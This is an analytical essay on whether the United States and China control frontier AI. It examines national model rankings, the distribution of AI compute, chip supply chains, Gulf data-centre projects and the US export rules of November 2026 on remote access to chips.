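Mistral uses American chips. When it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, it said it had trained the model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It also offers the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own platform, so a European customer who wants a more capable open model can get one from a French supplier.

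South Korea is the strongest country after the United States and China. Besides Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4, its models include SK Telecom's A.X K2, which Artificial Analysis scored at 35, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which scored 31. Kim reports that Artificial Analysis attributed the progress to local talent, public investment and competition created by the government's national model programme. The programme makes companies compete for a limited supply of chips and eliminates some companies after each round.

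South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a cabinet meeting in August that this could not continue. He had chosen the format because the country had so few chips. Korean models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters, while those of the largest American firms have several trillion. Bae promised more chips and data in 2027 for an attempt at a top-tier model. The chips come mostly from Nvidia, which announced plans in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 to the South Korean government and companies.

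A Morgan Stanley analysis from late 2025, reported in Asia Business Daily's *MS*, put South Korea closer to the top, with LG's Exaone 4.0 less than six months behind the leaders. That estimate looks generous, since LG's newer model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, about half of what the American leader had reached in June. But the index may undervalue Korean models. Artificial Analysis describes it as primarily a text-based, English-language test suite and measures multilingual ability separately.

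Canada's main developer is Cohere, in Toronto, which sells models to businesses and has concentrated on making them cheap to run. When it released Command A in 2025, it advertised that the model needed only two Nvidia chips. The later Command A+ finished outside the top 15 in Artificial Analysis's late-November test of practical work, and was therefore at least 136 Elo points behind the leader, which would beat it in more than two thirds of comparisons. In 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to 240 million Canadian dollars for compute. The company planned to spend it on a Canadian data centre that the American firm CoreWeave would run with Nvidia chips.

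Japan has several developers, none of them near the frontier in general ability. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, trained its 100-billion-parameter PLaMo-100B from scratch in 2024 and reported Japanese-language results competitive with GPT-4, which was released the previous year. Other firms adapted foreign models. The online retailer Rakuten, for example, built an early model on Mistral's published weights. Most of this work uses Nvidia chips, and the government pays part of the cost.

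In February 2026 the Indian start-up Sarvam AI presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch on Nvidia H100s made available by the government's IndiaAI programme. Sarvam concentrates on Indian languages, which do not count towards a score on an English-language index. In August 2026 neither Japan nor India had a model that scored above 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, so both were at least 18 points below the American leader.

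The United Arab Emirates has less than a tenth of Japan's population, but it started building large models earlier than most countries. A co-founder of Artificial Analysis highlighted it, along with France and South Korea, in a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, trained on about 4,000 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 released K2 Think, which they built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Like Japan and India, the Emirates had no model above 42 in August. The much larger data centres now being built in the Gulf mainly serve American companies.

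If Google DeepMind counts as being outside the United States and China, it is the only such laboratory to have led the frontier. It started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and many of its researchers still work in London. It trains its Gemini models on chips that Google designs. Its Gemini 4 Carbon came fourteenth in the late-November test.

DeepMind counts as an American laboratory for an agreement on releases, because Google holds the weights and runs the servers, and the US government can order Google not to release a model. Britain could still pass laws about research on its own territory, and its police and security services would have to handle any theft of secrets from DeepMind's London offices. A US–China agreement that required inspections inside laboratories would also need British consent.

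### American chips as a hold over other laboratories

A defender of the frontier-duopoly argument can reply that these laboratories hardly weaken it, because all of them rely on American chips and several also rely on American cloud companies. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, Washington could make other countries' laboratories respect it by threatening to cut off their supplies.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute, so a laboratory that lost access to American chips could not simply switch to Chinese ones. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including what they own abroad.

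Washington has also shown that it can cut off access to the models themselves. Al Majalla reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. But the risk of losing access gives other governments more reason to build their own models, and Al Majalla describes the European Union, Japan, Canada, India, Britain, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, South Korea and Singapore as investing in them. Most accept that they will depend on one of the two powers for some time, and hope that local models will at least give them more leverage.

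The threat also works better against a laboratory that wants to lead than against one content to follow. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about 200,000 Nvidia chips, and Washington could easily notice and block an order of that size. Mistral needed 3,000 for Large 3. Even if each of those chips counted as two H100s, they would make up less than 0.05% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI estimates at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

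Washington can refuse to sell Mistral more chips, but the ones already in its data centres will keep working for years. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18% of the world's compute, or around 3 million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China. American cloud companies own some of it and would have to follow US government orders, but the rest is far more than a laboratory needs to reach a level that the leaders passed a year earlier. A laboratory that starts from published weights, as the developers of K2 Think did, needs even fewer chips.

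Dependence on American technology therefore makes it unlikely that a third country will soon take the lead, which supports the premise under a strict cut-off. It does much less to stop laboratories there from following six to twelve months behind, and the premise omits these laboratories under a loose cut-off.

Using the threat would also have a downside for Washington, which would have to threaten allies over a limit they had no part in negotiating. Some of them could retaliate. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and South Korean companies supply much of the high-speed memory that Nvidia's chips need. If the American government tried to stop Motif or LG from releasing a model, it would be pressuring South Korea, a country that American chipmakers depend on.

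## Who controls AI computing power

The frontier-duopoly argument also requires that the United States and China control most of the world's compute. A government may have power over chips that are on its territory or that its companies own, rent, design or make. Suppose an American company designs a chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it, a Singaporean firm installs it in Malaysia and a Chinese developer rents it. Five governments then have some power over that chip, but none controls it completely.

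*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and finds that a country's companies and its territory can play very different parts in it. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, but only one activity takes place in the country. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. The report adds that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity is enough to establish government control.

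The percentages in the table are shares of the world's AI compute.

| Meaning of control | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | 72% | about 10% | delivered from 2022 to June 2026 |
| Chips its companies own | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% | end of 2025 |
| Chips its companies use, including rented ones | unknown | roughly a tenth | second half of 2026 |
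| Chips its companies design | 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia alone | 0.88 million from Huawei | output in 2026 |

### Where the 90% figure comes from

A common version of the claim puts the two countries' combined share at 90%. It has at least two origins, which measure different things.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) analysed a dataset of AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together in one place. About 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China, a combined 90%. These shares cover only the clusters the researchers found, and they show where the clusters are, not who owns them. The Federal Reserve (2026) made a similar chart from Epoch AI's data up to July 2025. It treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing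 infrastructure.

The other source is a University of Oxford dataset of data centres that American and Chinese companies run in any country. A count of data centres gives a small site the same weight as a huge one. It also treats an American company's data centre in Brazil as American, although Brazil's government could inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity.

Both versions come to about 90% by coincidence. Quoting the number without saying which version it is can easily suggest that the two governments control that share by both territory and ownership.

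### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's newer estimate by location is lower than 90%, at 82% (the 72% and 10% in the table combined). *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, so researchers can follow the finished chips from there through customs records. Epoch AI then adds China's domestic production. This method should capture chips in small and undisclosed data centres that a list of known clusters misses, which probably explains part of the difference.

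The American share of the world's new AI computing power is growing. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures published in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Over the whole period, China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power. It relies more on weak chips, partly because American export controls keep the strongest ones out.

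The largest data centres are even more concentrated in the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the 60 largest AI data centres, counting those under construction in July 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A frontier model has to be trained on one large cluster, so a country with many chips could still have few places to train such a model.

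### Who owns them

The five largest American owners increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and nearly 4 million of those came from chips it designs itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies' share had fallen over time to just over 5%, so Google had almost five times as much computing power as all of them combined.

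The United States and China together own at least 76% of AI computing power. The actual share must be higher, because the remaining 24% includes American companies such as CoreWeave and xAI.

The 5% figure excludes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%, and adding the highest would raise it to about 13%. The data also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so they omit those of smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head.

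The ownership figures are also out of date. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026, so most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old and isn't counted in those figures. The trend by location suggests that American companies' share has grown since the end of 2025.

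Ownership by a country's companies is not the same as ownership by its government. Epoch AI says its "China" category refers to companies based there. This distinction also applies to the American companies, some of which share ownership of their data centres with outside investors.

### Who rents and uses them

The companies that train the best-known models own very little compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. This makes little difference to Washington's power over them, because the developers and their cloud providers are all American and the government could give orders to either.

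The difference is greater for China, whose developers rent a lot of compute abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts remote access at nearly a quarter and smuggled chips at another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. On the institute's figures, the ownership estimate misses more than two fifths of the compute Chinese companies use.

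Nobody knows precisely how much AI computing power China has. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from supply, and a colleague's separate estimate from demand was nearly the same, but the article claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. By autumn, the Institute for Progress had estimated the total at 4.6 million, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

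A Chinese industry projection looks smaller still. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur project that China's AI computing power will reach 2,576.5 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An H100 performs about two million billion 8-bit operations per second, and about half as many 16-bit ones. The projection therefore equals about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if IDC counted 8-bit operations, or about 2.6 million if it counted 16-bit ones. Global Times does not specify the format.

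Converting any of these figures into a share of the world's compute requires an estimate of the world total, which is also uncertain. Liang reports that the 60 or so largest data centres have a combined capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of roughly 44 million in July 2026. Using the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million, Chinese companies would be using about a tenth of the total. The true share could well be half that, and is unlikely to be twice as high unless smuggling is much larger than anyone has estimated.

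### What China's share adds

The United States has 72% of AI computing power by location and 71% by ownership. Adding China raises those shares to 82% and 76%, so "duopoly" describes the two countries' position in AI models better than in chips.

The 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China is nearly twice China's share. If Washington chose partners by how much compute they hosted, a group of allies would matter more than Beijing, although that compute is spread across many countries.

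A supporter of the talks can answer that a country's share of computing power matters less than whether it has enough. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expects Chinese developers to have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, about 65% of them from American-designed chips. That leaves around 3 million from other chips, presumably almost all Chinese. Even if Chinese chips perform much worse than their specifications suggest, that would be enough for several clusters like the 200,000-chip one xAI used for Grok 4. Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips.

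This is a good reply, and it changes the premise's role in the argument. China belongs in the talks because it has the largest stock of compute that Washington cannot control, and that would still be a reason if its share fell to 3%. The two countries' combined share of 82% or 90% then adds very little to the case.

The imbalance would also make a limit on compute hard to negotiate. Under a shared cap of 15 million H100-equivalents, only the United States would have to stop building, and it would also have to shut down much of its existing compute. If each country froze its compute at the current level, the United States would keep a lead of about seven to one, which Beijing would have little reason to accept. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to one, so a freeze on training clusters would be even more lopsided. Washington and Moscow did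 not have this problem in 1972 because their missile forces were comparable in size.

The two governments have so far discussed cooperating through incident alerts and exchanges about testing, which do not require similar amounts of compute on both sides.

### Huawei and Nvidia

The gap is widest in chip design. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. With about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's, Huawei would produce less than 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. Epoch AI puts the upper limit at 6%.

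The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result using assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. It estimates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, their combined computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's total for that year, falling to 2% in 2027.

Other American companies besides Nvidia supply AI chips, so Huawei's share of the world market is lower than 4%. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own chips, shipped enough of them from July to September 2026 to equal about 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Huawei will probably produce in all of 2026.

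These figures measure theoretical computing power. Huawei's real disadvantage is probably larger, because its less mature software leaves more of each chip idle. It may be smaller for some work, such as running a finished model, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950 might match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, but this assumes the Huawei chip costs about $20,000, and there is no authoritative figure for its price.

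Huawei also needs foreign parts. A teardown of its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and that about 510,000 of them will use foreign high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. It estimates that another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories, so the domestic industry can't yet replace the imports. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

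### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Nvidia owns no factories and depends on other companies to build the chips it designs, as Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) explains. For its best chips, TSMC first prints billions of transistors on a slice of silicon in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory must sit right beside the processor, connected by thousands of tiny wires, because the processor would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. This memory is made of stacked chips, and South Korean companies dominate its production. Finally, a packaging plant, usually also in Taiwan, assembles the parts.

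The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has not let it sell them to China, so SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has to use older machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own machines that can close this gap before 2030.

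None of these three places builds the leading models, but all three have leverage because nobody can replace their factories quickly. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026 and says that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. With no spare capacity elsewhere, a long interruption in Taiwan or South Korea would stop most compute growth in both the United States and China, though chips already in data centres would keep working.

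Epoch AI modelled a shock to Taiwan's chip supply and a decoupling of the US and Chinese economies, and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. This may give Beijing a strong interest in keeping Taiwan's factories running, but the study concerns economic damage, and governments have accepted a lot of it in wars over territory.

The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could hardly interfere with incident alerts between the US and China, but they could affect an agreement to limit the growth of compute. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML would lose sales, and their governments would have to decide whether to enforce a limit they had not negotiated. A government that refused could leave its companies free to sell to buyers in third countries.

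Taiwan could be especially useful for checking such an agreement. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through its packaging plants, so inspectors there could count them before they spread across the world. Beijing, however, regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to an agreement that gave the government in Taipei a formal role. Washington could privately ask TSMC for its packaging records, but Beijing would then have to trust figures that came through the United States. Chips from SMIC would not appear in those records, so inspectors would have to count them in China.

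In practice, Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to cut off American customers, because they earn much of their export income from those customers and rely on the United States for their security. They use their position mainly to bargain, and Washington bargains back. According to Prospect, Taiwan promised to invest $250 billion in American chip production in return for tariff exemptions, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has told memory makers to build in America or pay a 100% tariff. Every advanced factory that TSMC builds in Arizona moves some production onto American territory, although the company remains Taiwanese. Taiwan's leverage will shrink if enough of these factories open, but that will take years.

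### Export controls as a hold on the chain

Defenders of the premise can argue that the role of foreign companies matters little because Washington can steer them. American law claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, for example, contain a light source from San Diego. In 2020 the Commerce Department used this rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company.

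A more recent American rule quickly changed how two foreign chipmakers do business with China. Foundries and packaging companies used to be able to certify for themselves that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer needed no American licence. The Commerce Department ended self-certification on 16 November 2026, in a rule that also restricts Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung have since begun to pause chip shipments to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu and to phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

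If the supply chain counts as partly American for this reason, the United States controls much more than 72% of the world's compute, because it can influence who gets nearly every advanced chip outside China. This strengthens the American half of the duopoly premise but makes China's share look smaller.

Enforcement is one limit on the controls. Huawei's 2025 chips still contained TSMC processors, five years after TSMC stopped supplying the company. ChinaTalk calls the new rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will apply it strictly. The department will decide on licences case by case and has not stated its criteria.

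Policy on chip sales also changes. ServerNews reports that Washington began accepting applications in January 2026 to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and that Beijing then in effect blocked the imports to help its own chipmakers. The two governments reversed their usual roles over this chip within a year. A foreign company that has given up Chinese customers at Washington's request may wonder whether an American competitor will soon be selling to them.

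Washington also needs willing partners. A Dutch or South Korean government that considered the rules too costly could protest, delay or ask for something in return, and Washington could not punish all its suppliers at once without hurting Nvidia. The State Department has started Pax Silica, an initiative to coordinate allies' chip and mineral supply chains. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) cites it as a sign that supply-chain security has become part of geopolitical strategy. The United States would have less need for the initiative if export rules alone were enough.

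Finally, the controls give Chinese companies a reason to stop buying foreign chips. The bank UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. That will be hard, because only about a fifth of the advanced memory made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is usable. But American export rules could affect a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips only through the foreign tools and parts that its suppliers still need, and only the Chinese government could limit what developers do with it.

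## American chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. In the Gulf, local companies are building very large data centres for American customers. In Southeast Asia, Chinese developers rent American chips that the US government does not let them buy. If the host governments control these chips, a country outside the US–China talks could train powerful models or rent the chips to others who would, which would weaken the premise that two countries control most compute.

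### The Gulf projects

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). It would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium behind the campus. The plan is for five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. At full capacity the campus could consume as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

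The only part with a detailed schedule is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI. G42 planned to start the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that phase as almost finished, but on 23 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach the full gigawatt in early 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents.

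War may change that schedule. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites unnamed Reuters sources who say the UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the timetable.

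Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a similar company, Humain, in May 2025. Nvidia said at the time that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000. In November 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. These are plans and do not show how many chips Humain runs today.

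| Project | Announced capacity | Confirmed running | Chip owner | Operator and main customer | American export terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | none by 23 November 2026 | probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle operate it, mainly for OpenAI | G42 needs no licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Rest of the UAE campus | 4 gigawatts | none | not settled | not settled | depends on the buyer |
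| Humain | 500 megawatts with Nvidia, 500 with xAI | unknown | Humain, for its own sites | Humain, with xAI as a customer | approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, with security and reporting duties |

Some American companies already run chips in the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, or about 7,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half a percent of what Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE.

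The UAE can now buy American chips on much better terms than in 2025. Since July 2026, the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) has let Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, buy advanced American chips without a licence. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries have the same right. The eight include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and the cloud company Core42 also have it, but only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply for approval again. Most other buyers in the country, including state-owned corporations, need a licence.

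### The ranking that puts the UAE second

A widely repeated ranking of countries by AI compute puts the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the UAE second with 23 million. These figures can't describe installed chips, because they add up to almost 63 million, while the whole world had perhaps about 44 million by July 2026. Earlier estimates of the world's total were lower than the ranking's figure for the UAE alone. Stanford HAI estimated that 17.1 million were installed, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million.

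The ranking probably counts data centres that companies have only announced. Even so, 23 million chips is hard to reach. The whole five-gigawatt campus would contain about 10 million if it held as many chips per gigawatt as Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE.

Stargate UAE's projected 2 million H100-equivalents would be less than 5% of the world's compute in July 2026, and a smaller share by the time it opens. But that is more than two fifths of the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese developers use. The full campus would exceed the 8.8 million that the institute expects them to have at the end of 2027. If the whole campus were built before China expanded much further, the UAE might become the second-largest host of AI compute without being in the talks.

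### What a host government could do

If the UAE quarrelled with Washington in 2028, with Stargate UAE running at full power, the government would not need to seize the chips from an American company, because G42 probably owns them. It could order G42 to end OpenAI's contract, and G42's engineers could then reset the servers and use them for other work. Taking over an Amazon or Microsoft data centre would mean sending in police and facing a compensation claim.

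If the UAE wanted more money, it could raise taxes or the price of electricity. OpenAI could not quickly move a gigawatt of computing elsewhere, so it might pay for some time before it left. The UAE could also refuse inspections, since it would have no duty to admit inspectors if Washington and Beijing agreed to count each other's chips. The US Commerce Department already has an export control officer in the country who works with Emirati authorities to stop illegal resale, but the UAE might not accept a Chinese inspector.

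The UAE could also train its own models. At the computing density Epoch AI projects, the first 200 megawatts would hold at most about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and probably fewer, because the earliest chips will be less efficient than those of 2028. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 400,000 H100-equivalents would take about five weeks to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. The UAE would still need the code, data and engineers. G42's K2 Think started from a Chinese model's weights, so the UAE has lacked more than chips.

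OpenAI's models might be worth more to a hostile host than the chips. To serve customers from data centers in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep copies of its model weights on servers there. Encryption would make the weights harder to steal, but whoever controls the building has physical access and plenty of time. The Biden administration introduced export controls on some model weights in January 2025, but Washington never enforced them. The Commerce Department formally removed the controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

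Finally, G42 could rent the chips to others. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). A foreign customer could then train a model on American chips without any American company taking part.

### What Washington could withhold

Washington's main threat is to ban chip sales, which would hurt the UAE only gradually. Epoch AI cites reports of an agreement that lets G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, so a ban would deprive the UAE of about that many in the first year. The chips already installed would keep running, because they do not need Nvidia's permission to start. Nvidia could refuse to repair or replace them as they failed, and could withhold software updates. The UAE's cluster would shrink slowly and fall further behind American clusters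 each year.

Cutting off cloud accounts would work faster. Amazon and Microsoft could close the accounts of Emirati companies and agencies, and OpenAI could stop serving them. Washington briefly used this kind of power in June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's models.

The UAE also relies on the United States for its defence. American aircraft are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, next to the Stargate site. Because the UAE is within range of Iranian missiles, its government would take a great risk by seizing American computers. A quarrel would hurt the United States too, since it needs the base and, according to the Federal Register, Emirati investment in the country is worth more than $1 trillion.

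The two sides' powers therefore work on different timescales. The UAE could take control of installed chips within days, while Washington could stop the country from keeping up over several years. Washington's power matters more in determining who builds next year's strongest model, but the installed chips would be enough to train a dangerous model a year or two behind the leaders.

### How Chinese developers rent American chips

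A Chinese developer that rents compute in Malaysia sends its code and data to the data centre, trains the model there and copies the finished weights to China, without the chips ever entering the country.

The practice grew out of a gap in American law. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The department did not say whether the ban covered selling computing time to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had earlier advised that a provider of computing time exports nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of American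 AI chips.

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute, which would mean Chinese developers rent about 1.1 million H100-equivalents abroad. That is more than twice the maximum capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE. Chinese AI companies tried to secure more overseas capacity in November because they expected a ban, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

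### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department announced the ban on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the ban, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore drafting limits on China's access to compute while he prepared the AI dialogue with Beijing.

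The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has two main parts that affect data centres abroad, and they work differently.

One part applies in every country and requires an exporter to get a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. Other parties also need a licence if they later use their existing chips to provide such access. Operators that already rented to Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The same rules cover customers from Macau and all other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

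The other part applies only to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted. Every shipment of advanced chips to these countries needs a licence unless the recipient's ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. Officials will decide on each application separately and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The department can add countries to the list and threatens import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

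American companies are exempt, so Microsoft can keep filling data centres in Malaysia with chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Over time this should put more of the region's compute in the hands of companies under US jurisdiction.

#### How much the limit still allows

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 counts as 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same number from TechCrunch.

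At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take about five and a half months to perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates went into training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A Chinese developer willing to wait that long could therefore train a strong 2025 model without exceeding the limit, if it ran the preliminary experiments elsewhere. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years on the same chips.

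A developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of many data centres. The rule counts sites together if they share work over a network, so the developer could not use them for one large training run without exceeding the limit. It could still use each site separately to answer customers' questions, but replacing all the compute that Chinese developers now rent abroad would take nearly 1,500 unconnected data centres, which is hardly practical.

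Another gap is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. The exemption covers only chips used exclusively for this purpose, but an operator could switch them to training a language model without moving any equipment. An inspector would see the same servers either way.

#### Who has to enforce it

Companies that sell chips do much of the enforcement. They must find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and if the data centre will not provide the information, the law presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Sellers must also tell buyers that any later change to such a use needs approval, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because these checks are for owners in embargoed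 countries, they could miss a terrorist group that rented chips through a company in Turkey, for example.

The department's legal authority is less certain for rented computing time than for shipments. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but the new rule depends on existing law being enough. BIS also now claims that the 2023 ban always covered data centres that mainly served Chinese companies, and it advises firms that broke the ban to report themselves. A company that relied on the older advice for three years has good reason to challenge this in court.

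Like earlier export controls, the rule gives Chinese developers a reason to switch to Chinese chips. If they switched, Washington could no longer find out what they rent in Malaysia or threaten to cut off the supply. The rule may also make the Chinese delegation less willing to agree to anything in the talks.

### Chips smuggled through Malaysia

Smuggling differs from renting because the chips themselves enter China. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

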